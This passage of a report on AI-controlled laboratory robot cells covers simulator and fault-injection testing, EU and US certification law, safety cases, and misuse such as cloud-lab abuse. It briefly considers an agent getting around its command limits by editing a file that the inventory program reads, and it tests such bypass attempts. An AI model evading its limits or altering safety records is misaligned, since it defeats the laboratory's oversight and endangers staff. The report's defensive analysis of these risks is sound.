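| The script omits picking up the vial | Missed | A gripper sensor or a camera, which the testbed lacked |
| The pickup position is too low | Caught with an empty gripper, missed with a vial in it | Count the vial as part of the arm |
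| The arm receives an impossible position and silently skips the move | Missed | Check the path in the simulator |

RABIT caught 8 of the 16 changes at first and 12 after the team had improved it. The simulator caught one more, the skipped move, because it checked the arm's whole path. An arm that should travel from A to C through B to avoid an obstacle may hit the obstacle if it skips B. Only the testbed revealed the low pickup position with a vial in the gripper, and there the vial hit the platform before RABIT raised an alarm.

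The collision between the two arms was hard to prevent because each arm has its own coordinate system. When the team converted both systems to a common one, the positions were off by 3 cm on average, which is wider than many vials. A digital twin with an error of that size could show two arms passing safely when the real arms would collide.

The initial 50% detection rate is probably the best guide to how RABIT would do with new bugs, because the team improved RABIT after seeing these. With only 16 bugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as the chance of catching a bug in practice. The improved rules caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, and two of the four they missed would only have wasted chemicals. There were no false alarms.

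The first errors in the real laboratory were in RABIT's description of the equipment. A researcher spent about three hours entering the devices, and the team spent another four correcting the entries. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus. After the corrections, RABIT caught every unsafe command the researcher tried, including a request for more solid than a vial could hold, but it did not account for people nearby.

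Checking the rules added about 0.03 seconds per command. Adding the simulator brought the delay to about 2 seconds and more than doubled the running time, mainly because of its graphical display. That delay is acceptable in testing but would be a nuisance in daily work.

### What LabUtopia and Chemistry3D model

RABIT's simulator contains no chemistry at all. Two research simulators go further, though neither would reliably reveal the chlorine in the example cell.

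*LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the simulated laboratory in which Yang and colleagues later tested their LabGuard monitors. The simulator models rigid objects, soft objects and liquids. It represents liquids as particles and shifts them at each step so that they do not crowd together. Its chemistry database lists properties such as colour, molar mass and pH for 200 substances. When substances mix, the language model GPT-4o mini predicts the reaction, and the simulator displays the new colour or product.

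Using GPT-4o mini to predict reactions lets LabUtopia cover many of them with little effort, but it makes the simulator's chemistry as fallible as the language model's. If GPT-4o mini overlooks a dangerous reaction, the simulated liquids stay harmless, and an agent with the same gap in its knowledge would pass the test. A laboratory that used LabUtopia for safety tests would need to replace these predictions with a checked table of reactions for its own chemicals.

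LabUtopia is better suited to showing how small errors in movement add up. In a seven-step beaker-cleaning task, the better of two learned controllers succeeded at the first step in 99.3% of attempts and at the seventh in 1.6%. However, LabUtopia's success test for pouring depends on the container's position, tilt and stability, not on where the liquid lands, so a robot could spill acid and still pass.

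*Chemistry3D* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses explicit chemical calculations instead. For inorganic chemistry, the simulator has a list of 65 basic reactions, which it can combine into more than 1,000. It finds a reaction that matches the ingredients, determines which ingredient runs out first, and calculates the products, heat, temperature, colour and pH. For organic chemistry, it uses an outside prediction tool.

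Suppose a robot mixes 50 millilitres each of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide solution, both at one mole per litre. The amount that reacts is 0.05 moles. According to the simulator's database, each mole releases 55.9 kilojoules, so the total heat Q is about 2,800 joules. The temperature rise is

ΔT = Q / (C × ρ × V) = 2,800 / (4.18 × 1 × 100) ≈ 6.7 °C

where C is the heat capacity of water in joules per gram and degree, ρ is its density in grams per millilitre, and V is the volume in millilitres. A student who did the experiment in an insulated cup would measure about the same.

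Chemistry3D's list of 65 reactions includes four reactions of hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, with hydrogen peroxide, iron ions and two sulfur compounds. It doesn't include the reaction of bleach with hydrochloric acid, which produces chlorine gas, so if an agent drained both into the simulated waste container, the simulator would show no gas. Users can add reactions, but only for hazards they already know about.

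Two simplifications also matter for safety. The pH calculation ignores weak acids, so it would give vinegar a neutral pH. Reactions follow a fixed exponential curve that heat can't speed up, so the simulator can't show a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat, until the container boils over or bursts.

### Choosing what to simulate

Even a good simulator reveals only the faults its scenarios provoke. The first scenarios come from the hazard analysis. For each entry in the table of unsafe control actions, a tester can recreate the listed context in the simulator and see whether the unsafe command gets through.

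The tester can then vary quantities such as volume, temperature, speed and position. Testing all combinations of five quantities with four values each would take 1,024 runs, but 16 well-chosen runs include every pair of values. Those 16 are enough for hazards that need two conditions, such as acid in the container and a command to add bleach, but may miss hazards that need three.

A particularly useful way to test a language model is to change just one fact that should affect its decision. *Labference* does this with pairs of scenarios that share a goal and rule but differ in the evidence. In its weighing task, the scale reading means the robot must add another 50 grams in one scenario and 20 in the other, so a robot that adds 50 grams regardless of the reading passes only the first. In the example cell, a pair could differ only in whether the waste container's record lists acid.

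A program can also search for failures. It measures how close each run came to an accident, for instance by the smallest distance between the arm and the glass, and changes the scenario to make that distance smaller. In a few hundred runs, a search may find a collision that random tests would miss. But it can't show how often the collision would happen in normal use, because it deliberately chooses scenarios that make collisions more likely.

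### Injecting faults

In ordinary scenarios the equipment works, but fault injection shows what happens when a camera freezes or a gripper slips. In the car industry, engineers inject faults into real controllers connected to simulated vehicles. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) explains that such a test has to define the fault's type, location and timing. The test of driver rule R2 freezes the image in the camera feed just before someone puts a plate in the reader. The timing matters because the same fault would probably do no harm at night, with nobody in the laboratory.

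Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, inject eight kinds of fault into simulated robot tasks:

- hiding an object from the camera
- deleting the target from an instruction
- swapping the roles of two objects or arms
- moving an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying one arm
- changing when one arm lets go of an object that it is handing to the other

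One simulation study used six tasks and two learned controllers. Before each run, the software rules out faults that don't apply to the task, such as a handover fault in a task without a handover. After the run, it checks whether the fault occurred, whether the robot broke a safety rule, and whether it completed the task. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule, so a test that measured only task completion would have scored all 82 as successes.

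Of 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault, 63 produced valid evidence. EAST exposed the robots to dangerous conditions about as often as a random choice of valid tests did, but it covered the possible faults more systematically.

A simulation test can easily inject a different fault from the intended one. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tried to delay a simulated robot's position data by about 0.6, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of data when the planner requested it, so the delay was half a second in every run. If Joy had not noticed and reported this, the results would have suggested that a delay of 1.5 seconds was no worse than one of 0.6.

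Joy also ran every test with two planners, the language model Llama-3 and a fixed program, under identical starting conditions. With delayed data, slipping grips and unreachable positions, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. A better language model would probably not have prevented the 27 failures, because the fixed program failed in the same runs. This comparison helps developers decide whether to improve the model or the gripper.

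In another 15 runs, Joy corrupted the text of the plans. Llama-3 failed every time and the fixed program always succeeded, but the comparison means little because the fixed program sends its plan directly rather than as text. Llama-3's failures were also safe because a format check rejected the damaged plans before the arm moved. Joy tested one task and one language model, with five runs per planner at each fault strength, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

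### Estimating a rare failure

Random tests are a poor way to measure rare accidents. Suppose the arm in the example cell places a plate in the reader with a sideways error *x* that is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1 mm. The plate hits the reader's drawer if *x* is more than 4 mm. The probability of a collision is then about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 31,600 placements.

A tester who did not know this figure and simulated 10,000 random placements would have a 73% chance of seeing no collisions. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 collisions, or about 3.2 million runs.

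Importance sampling reduces this number by making the rare event common and then correcting for it. The tester draws the errors from a normal distribution centred on 4 mm, so about half of the placements end in a collision. Each collision counts only in proportion to how much likelier its error is in reality than in the shifted distribution. For this example, the weight is

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

with *x* in millimetres. An error of 4.2 mm has a weight of e^(−8.8), so it counts as about 1/6,600 of a collision. The tester adds up the weights of all collisions and divides by the total number of runs. About 450 runs then give the same precision as 3.2 million random ones.

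That precision applies only to the simulated cell. More runs would increase it without correcting for differences between the simulated cell and the real one. If someone has moved the real reader by 1 mm, so that only 3 mm of clearance remain, the true probability of a collision is one in 740 per placement. With 100 placements a day, the plate would hit the drawer about once a week rather than once every ten months, as the simulation predicts.

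A cause that the simulator leaves out can matter even more. If a plate sticks to the gripper once in 10,000 placements and always hits the drawer as a result, sticking causes three times as many collisions as the simulated errors.

To calculate the weights, the tester must also know how often each error occurs in reality. An engineer can measure placement errors, but nobody has a comparable distribution for the requests that scientists will type or the unusual replies that a model will give. The tester can still use importance sampling on the arm, but has to test the agent's decisions separately.

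### Liquids, glass, foam and reactions

Rigid objects are the easiest part of a laboratory to simulate. Darvish and colleagues report that workflows developed in the MATTERIX simulator also ran on a real robot arm, and on an arm combined with a liquid handler. This result supports using a digital twin to plan movements, but it provides less evidence about simulating spills and fumes, which depend on finer details.

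Particle-based simulators model small amounts of liquid poorly. If each particle is 1 mm across, it represents about half a microlitre, so a full well contains about 400 particles but a one-microlitre drop on a pipette tip contains only two. Two particles can't reproduce the surface tension that determines whether a real drop stays on the tip or falls into the next well.

Glass is difficult because cameras see through it and depth sensors measure it badly. LabUtopia therefore leaves out depth images by default. Chemistry3D trained image-recognition networks on simulated pictures of transparent containers to see how well the results carried over to real ones. The best network labelled 99.2% of pixels correctly, but most pixels show the background, which inflates this figure. On a stricter measure, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined area, it scored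 0.758 out of 1.

None of the three simulators appears to model foam or bubbles. In the Genentech pilot, Claude retried a failed pipetting step in the same well, which caused trouble on the real equipment. Retrying would do no harm in a simulation without bubbles, so a simulated test might reward it.

The best way to measure the gap is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on the real equipment, from the same starting conditions, and compare the results pair by pair. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such pairs to correct a simulator's estimate and put a confidence interval around it. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

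corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a simulator predicts spills in 2% of 1,000 runs with coloured water. The laboratory repeats 50 scenarios on the real cell and gets six spills, but the simulator had predicted only one of those six and no others. The real spill rate in those 50 runs is 5/50, or 10 percentage points, higher than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 12%, give or take about 8.5 points at 95% confidence. The 50 real runs alone would have given 12%, give or take 9 points. The 1,000 simulated runs barely narrowed the margin of error because the simulator failed to predict most of the spills.

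A second simulator predicts spills in 10% of the 1,000 runs, and in five of the six runs where the real cell spilled. The corrected rate is again 12%, but the margin of error shrinks to about 4 percentage points. A laboratory should therefore check whether the simulator fails in the same runs as the real cell, as well as whether their averages agree.

Paired runs can't directly check a rate such as one collision in 31,600, because fifty real placements would most likely produce no collision even if the true rate were one in 740. Measuring the placement errors is more informative. Fifty measurements would give the average error to within about 0.3 mm, enough to reveal a reader that has moved by 1 mm. They would give the standard deviation with a standard error of about 10%, and an error of that size matters. If the true standard deviation were 1.1 mm instead of 1 mm, collisions would be more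 than four times as frequent as the simulation predicted.

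## Who approves such a system, on what argument, and when does the approval lapse?

After simulations, fault injection and trial runs with coloured water, someone has to decide whether the results justify running the example cell with real acid and bleach. In both the European Union and the United States, that person usually works for the laboratory or for the company that built the cell, while outside bodies mostly examine individual parts.

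### Component, arm, cell and organisation

| What someone approves | Who usually does it | What the approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as the door switch | Its maker, sometimes with an outside testing body | Whether the switch stops the right motors |
| The bare arm | Its maker, often with a voluntary certificate from a testing company | The gripper, the load, the task and everything nearby |
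| The finished cell | The integrator, or the laboratory if it built the cell itself | What people do with the cell afterwards |
| Use of the cell at work | The employer | Faults that only the maker could find |
| The organisation | An auditor | Whether any particular cell is safe |

Suppose a testing company has certified that the arm stops reliably when its safety input opens, and the laboratory then connects an agent. The certificate remains true, but it never covered the gripper, the acid in the plate, the recorded position of the heater or the shared waste container, and it doesn't cover the driver or the agent. It also depends on certain safety settings, so it loses its value if the agent can change them.

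Certificates for organisations are even less direct evidence that the equipment is safe. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, an auditor checks whether an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews them regularly, so a laboratory whose equipment drains bleach into acid could still pass.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It treats machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole as a single machine, so the entire example cell counts as one. A bare arm is "partly completed machinery", so its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, but no CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a finished product meets EU law.

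Whoever builds the finished cell is its manufacturer, even a laboratory that builds it only for its own use. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and keeps the documents for at least ten years.

The Regulation's safety requirements also cover hazards that the robot and laboratory standards leave out. Products that a machine uses or creates must not endanger people, and a machine that uses fluids must prevent risks from filling, use, recovery and draining. These two requirements cover chlorine from the waste container. A piece that the machine holds must not fall, which covers the plate of acid in the gripper. The requirements set goals, and the manufacturer chooses how to meet them.

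Several others apply directly to a cell under an agent's control:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Losing the network connection must not do so either. If the model's server stops replying while a plate is on the heater, the heater still has to switch off in time.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of safety functions if the change could be dangerous.
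- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and keep evidence of changes to its software and configuration.

An official guide, which is not legally binding, will give manufacturers some help in interpreting these rules. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a group of national and Commission experts endorsed the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. One of them covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate interference with software and data.

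### When an outside body has to examine the machine

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. Most machines don't need one; the manufacturer checks the machine and declares that it complies. Industrial robots are not on the EU's list of machinery with stricter procedures, so using a language model to write the example cell's programs would not by itself make a notified body necessary.

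Part A of the list includes safety components and systems embedded in machines that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body must always take part in assessing these, by examining a sample of the product, approving the manufacturer's quality system, or verifying an individual machine. The last option would suit a one-off cell.

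An agent that plans experiments in the example cell is outside Part A as long as nobody relies on it for protection. If the laboratory leaves out driver rule R1 and relies on the model to keep bleach away from acid, the model performs a safety function. It is harder to say whether the model is also "self-evolving", because the Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term. It could cover any behaviour learned from data, or only behaviour that keeps changing in use. The narrower reading would exclude a hand-detection network with fixed weights, but arguably not an agent that saves notes from one run and uses them in the next.

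The official guide doesn't settle this yet. IBF Solutions reports that the drafting group's text on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October 2026. A laboratory that wants to rely on a learned safety function should assume it needs a notified body until the guide or a court narrows the term.

Part B lists other products, including devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), a manufacturer may declare conformity for these products without a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the Commission has published, and products that follow them count as meeting the legal requirements they cover. A company selling a camera that uses a neural network to detect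 people would therefore probably need a notified body even on the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until that decision is adopted, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

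The resulting certificate can be narrow. In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the bodies agree that when a machine has an embedded learning system in Part A, they assess only that system. A notified body could therefore approve the hand-detection network in the example cell without checking what drains into the waste container.

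Type-examination certificates, which follow the examination of a sample, last at most five years from the date of issue. A manufacturer that received one in July 2026 can't use it until January 2027, which leaves at most about four and a half years of use.

### When a change makes the laboratory the manufacturer

Suppose the laboratory bought the cell with a fixed program and connects an agent a year later. If this is a substantial modification, the laboratory takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects, and has to assess conformity again. Under the European Union's definition, a change has to meet all of these conditions:

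- Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It therefore requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or new measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Connecting the agent is a digital change, and it increases the risk of chlorine if both liquids share a container. The last condition, whether the change requires modifying the safety control system, is harder to judge. If safe operation requires a chlorine sensor that shuts valves through the cell's safety controller, the change probably qualifies. If a second waste container is enough, it probably doesn't, so the safest remedy can also require the least paperwork. A laboratory gains no legal advantage by leaving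 out a necessary sensor, because the test is what the change requires.

The definition seems better suited to moving parts than to chemistry. The protection a cell needs might be a rule such as R1 in ordinary driver software, but it is unclear whether adding that rule would count as adding a protective device. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on guidance about substantial modification, and the four chapters published since then don't cover the subject.

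A manufacturer can avoid some of this uncertainty by covering planned changes in the original risk assessment. For example, the manufacturer might allow any model that controls the cell through the same 20 commands and specify which tests are required after each update. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device together with the device.

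### Research equipment

The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This covers a rig that a doctoral student builds for one project and then dismantles. It doesn't easily cover a standing cell that serves many projects, because the cell's use isn't temporary and the commercial arm inside it was not designed specially for research. The old directive had the same exclusion, and the Commission's guide to that directive limited it to equipment that goes out of use when the research project it was built for ends.

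The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, separately excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory's own agent might qualify, but a general-purpose model from a commercial supplier was not developed solely for research.

Whichever exclusion applies, European workplace law still requires an employer to assess the risks of equipment and chemicals and to protect the technician. A robot cell that analyses patients' samples may also fall under the law on diagnostic devices, where the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems still apply in full.

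### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, good training data, logging and human oversight. These were due to apply to some AI in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that on 27 July 2026. High-risk AI in machinery now falls under only a few provisions of the AI Act, including the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

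The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid it just by calling its agent an automation tool. Whether a wrong command would endanger anyone depends on the rest of the cell. If the cell has a working door switch and separate waste containers, a wrong command might only spoil a plate.

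An AI safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the product must also be assessed by an outside body. The example cell doesn't require this assessment, so its agent would probably not be high-risk even if a wrong command could release chlorine. The same was true before the Omnibus, which changed little for agents that only give commands but matters more for AI that protects people, such as the network that detects hands.

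*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in the policy magazine Social Europe, calls the change "concerning" because workers can die if such AI fails. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The criticism may prove too pessimistic, because the European Union has committed itself to a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But between January 2027 and August 2028, a manufacturer may have to work without detailed AI requirements for machinery. In the meantime, it can use standards written for the AI Act once the Commission has cited them.

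### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of CE marking for a robot cell, and most of the responsibility lies with the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, inspects workplaces but doesn't approve machines. It has no standard specifically for robots and instead applies its general rules on machine guards and on cutting off energy during maintenance. It also uses the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Most laboratories that use hazardous chemicals also need a written chemical hygiene plan.

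ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. An employer who ignores it therefore takes a legal risk, though nobody checks compliance before the robot cell starts operating.

Private laboratories recognised by OSHA test electrical products and put their marks on them. One might test the liquid handler against the American version of IEC 61010-1, mainly for electric shock, fire and mechanical hazards. OSHA can accept the manufacturer's own finding that custom-made electrical equipment is safe, if the employer keeps the test data for inspection. These tests would not normally cover the agent's choice of commands.

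Federal OSHA rules don't cover employees of state and local governments. States can extend protection to them through their own approved plans, but not all do, so technicians at two state universities could work with identical robot cells but have different legal protection.

In Europe, the maker has to produce a documented safety argument before the cell runs, although often nobody outside the company reads it. An American employer may not have to produce one until after an accident.

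### Schemes for AI-controlled robots

Few certification schemes specifically cover AI-controlled robots. Nvidia, which sells computers for robots, has an accredited inspection laboratory that started with self-driving cars and now also covers robotics. It checks functional safety, cybersecurity and AI safety together, which is useful because a weakness in one can undermine another. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in the success of products built on its platform, and such an inspection would not cover the chemicals in a particular work cell.

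The European Union now lists codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies can assess under the AI Act, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The product codes leave out machinery and robots because machinery has moved to its own regulation. No scheme from 2025 or 2026 appears to certify a robot arm, the agent controlling it and the chemistry it carries out together.

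### A safety case for the example cell

Without such a scheme, the laboratory needs its own argument that the cell is safe. A safety case usually divides its main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Two guides from the University of York adapt the method to AI. AMLAS, published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, covers components that learn from data and has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers write an argument and collect evidence for it. A laboratory could do this for the network that detects hands, but not for a rented language model.

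SACE, a companion guide from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Developers who follow it define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and show what happens when the system leaves that context. SACE fits the example cell better because the most important protections are outside the model.

A safety case for the cell might start like this:

The top claim is that the cell is acceptably safe for the technician, people at nearby benches and the building while it runs plate assays within its operating domain.

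**Operating domain.** The agent can use 20 commands and 12 listed liquids. The arm carries only plates with lids, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The heater stays below 95 °C and never heats flammable liquids. One trained technician refills the cell.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm doesn't move while someone can reach it | Reliability calculation for the door stop, and measured stopping times |
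| Incompatible liquids don't meet | A chemist's review of all pairs, and tests of R1 with water |
| Harmful liquids stay in their containers | Drop and stop tests with coloured water, and a check of every liquid against the heater limit |
| The agent can't bypass its commands or edit safety records | Attempts to do so from the agent's account |
| The cell reaches a safe state after a fault | Fault injection, including loss of the network and a frozen camera |

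None of these claims concerns the model's judgment, because this safety case gives the model no credit as a safety measure.

"Acceptably safe" also needs a numerical limit. Suppose the laboratory accepts one injury in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. A door stop at performance level d fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or about 0.009 times a year. If one failure in ten injures someone before anyone notices the fault, the door contributes at most about 0.0009 injuries a year, well within the limit.

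For the waste container, suppose the technician changes it 50 times a year and, once in 200 changes, scans in a half-full container as clean. Half the time, the next liquid is incompatible with what is inside, and one release of chlorine in ten injures someone:

50 × 1/200 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.0125 injuries a year

This alone exceeds the limit and is about 14 times the door's contribution. The weakest point is the record of the container's contents, which R1 relies on.

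Separate containers for acid and bleach, with connectors that don't fit each other, would remove most of this risk. A more reliable door switch or a better model would hardly change it. The figures are invented, but a laboratory can do the same calculation with its own.

Safety cases can also mislead the people who write them. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The staff of a laboratory whose cell has run for a year without an accident could easily make the same assumption. One remedy is to have someone who didn't write the case try to disprove it, starting with the container record.

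### Four changes

A declaration of conformity has no expiry date, but the manufacturer has to keep it up to date. A safety case can lapse when the cell changes, because it applies only to the cell it describes. The table shows which evidence would need renewing after each of four common changes.

| Change | Evidence that stays valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Door stop, chemical review, tests of R1 | Attempts to bypass the commands, fault injection with the agent connected, rate of false stops |
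| Changed prompt | The same | A shorter version of the same tests |
| New instrument | Chemical review, if the instrument adds no liquids and doesn't heat or process them differently | Hazard analysis, arm paths, stopping times, emergency stop, safe states |
| New chemical | Door stop and access limits | Chemical review, tests of R1, heater and spill checks, ventilation |

A new model version has a limited effect on the safety case, because the case never relied on the old version's judgment. But a more capable model may get around its limits in ways the old one did not, for example by changing a file that the inventory program reads. It may also cause more false stops. If the laboratory had given the model some credit as a monitor, it would have to repeat the test supporting that credit in full. The laboratory should use a fixed version where the supplier allows it, since an update could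 otherwise invalidate the evidence without anyone noticing.

A prompt is easier to change than a model, and a scientist may edit it several times a day. Requiring a long review for each edit would encourage people to make changes without telling anyone. If the safety case doesn't depend on the prompt, it should be enough to store each version and run automatic tests overnight. If the prompt contains the only rule against mixing acid and bleach, it becomes safety-critical data, which the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to identify and protect. A laboratory that wants to edit prompts freely therefore has a practical reason to put its safety rules somewhere else.

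Suppose the new instrument is a centrifuge with three commands: open, load and spin. The table of unsafe control actions gains 12 boxes. The arm needs new positions and must not enter the centrifuge while the rotor is turning. The emergency stop must also cover the centrifuge, and stopping the arm halfway through loading must leave the tubes in a safe place. If these requirements mean connecting the centrifuge's lid to the arm's safety controller, the change is probably a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer planned for it.

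A new chemical can be the most dangerous of the four changes and the easiest to miss, because the technician only adds a bottle and a line in the inventory. Suppose the bottle contains ammonia, which forms toxic chloramines with bleach. Separate containers for acid and bleach don't prevent this if the agent drains the ammonia into the bleach container. Adding a thirteenth liquid requires a chemist's review and tests of R1 on 25 new ordered pairs (13² − 12²).

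Adding a bottle would rarely count legally as a substantial modification, because the machine and its safety controls stay the same. The law may therefore require no new conformity assessment for a change that invalidates a central claim of the safety case. The limits on the operating domain do block the change if the driver refuses every liquid that isn't on the approved list.

Approval should also lapse after some unexpected findings. If a technician finds liquid in a container that the record lists as clean, the assumed error rate of one in 200 may be wrong, even though nobody has changed anything. The laboratory should then stop using the shared container until it has checked that rate.

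### Is there anything to certify against?

A laboratory that builds its own robot cell can be manufacturer, employer and user at once. It writes and accepts its own risk assessment, and it benefits from starting early. Outsiders might not read the safety argument until someone is hurt. People who want independent certification think this places too much trust in one organisation. The Nimrod case supports them, but outside review isn't a guarantee either, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised.

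The main objection is that no agreed test exists for an agent that controls equipment. TS 22440, the planned specification for AI in functional safety, is still in development. Benchmark scores can't be converted into accident rates, and a laboratory could remove guards it needs because it trusts a certificate based on such a score. Suppliers also replace models every few months, so a notified body's certificate for a particular version might soon be out of date.

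This is a good objection to certifying a language model as safe, but much of the example cell's safety case doesn't depend on the model. An assessor can run tests whose expected results are already clear: measure the stopping time, send R1 every pair of liquids, try to edit the inventory from the agent's account, and scan in a half-full container as clean.

For the parts without a standard test, an assessor can examine the safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, already requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. But two assessors may reach different conclusions about the same case, so the quality of the assessor matters more than in an ordinary test.

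Under the Machinery Regulation, the European Union puts a type of machinery in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and either harmonised standards are lacking or the methods of risk assessment are uncertain. A notified body then has to examine it. Agent-controlled laboratories could meet the condition on standards or risk assessment. It is less clear whether they present a serious potential risk, because the Commission bases its decision partly on accident data, and hardly any exist for such laboratories.

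Outside assessment seems justified when a wrong command could injure people beyond the enclosure, for example by releasing chlorine. Requiring it for every cell would be excessive, because a cell that moves harmless buffers behind a locked door can hurt few people, and the fee might exceed the price of the arm. When a cell is assessed, the certificate should specify the cell, its liquids, its guards and the procedure for changes, and include no claim about how well the model behaves.

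## Does a laboratory that is safe to operate also resist misuse?

Suppose a concert hall stamps paid tickets with a purple ink, which its supplier mixes from red and blue food dye in a secret ratio. A forger gets a sample and asks the agent in the example cell to find the ratio. The liquid handler fills a plate with 96 mixtures, the arm carries it to the reader, and the agent uses the readings to design a new set closer to the sample. Every volume fits in its well, the door stays shut, and both dyes are on the list of approved liquids, so the cell operates without fault while helping someone forge tickets.

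The table of unsafe control actions does not cover this run, which is wrong because of who wants the ink and why. The commands don't include that information, so they would have been identical if the ink supplier had typed the same request, and nobody would have objected.

A hazard analysis looks for ways the system could cause harm that nobody intends, while a misuse analysis assesses how much the system would help someone who intends harm. A misuse analysis also has to account for people trying again after a refusal. If a check misses 1% of forbidden requests, independently each time, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance falls to about 2% if the laboratory suspends the account after two refusals until a member of staff has talked to the customer. A misuse check therefore has to count refusals, whereas a safety control such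 as a speed limit does not.

Researchers worry most about misuse involving dangerous biological agents, which biosecurity measures are meant to prevent. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity, and points out that a protocol can do harm even if no robot carries it out. An interlock that stops an arm does not prevent someone from using instructions the agent has already given them. A laboratory therefore also has to decide which requests its agent may answer, which databases the agent may use, and who is responsible for those decisions.

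### What automation changes

Automation reduces the hands-on skill a person needs to run an experiment, because the people who built the equipment have already supplied some of it. It also allows far more attempts. A search on the scale of GPT-5's project at Ginkgo is useful for harmful goals as well as beneficial ones.

Customers operate a cloud laboratory remotely, over the internet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper for a European network of non-proliferation institutes, describes the steps. A customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer either sends in samples or uses the provider's materials. During the run, customers can often follow the data in near-real time and change their instructions. Afterwards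 they receive the results and sometimes a physical product.

The provider could run a check at each of these steps. Checking only the original plan would not cover instructions that the customer changes halfway through.

The people who might notice a problem may also be far apart. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research community's roadmap, notes that someone can design an experiment in one jurisdiction and have robots carry it out in another. Customers can also divide work among facilities. If two laboratories each did half of the colour matching, neither would have a record of the whole project.

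Brockmann and colleagues think that a cloud laboratory could help only with developing and testing a weapon, and that production on a military scale would almost certainly attract attention. Customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and understand where it is likely to fail.

*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people overestimate the present risk from cloud laboratories. It counts only a handful of commercial ones. The research institute RAND identified 15 organisations in 2025, but the post describes most of them as internal platforms closed to outside scientists. Contracts at one provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and customers have to adapt their protocols with the provider's staff, who ask what the protocols are for. The post still supports building safeguards now, because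 automation will improve.

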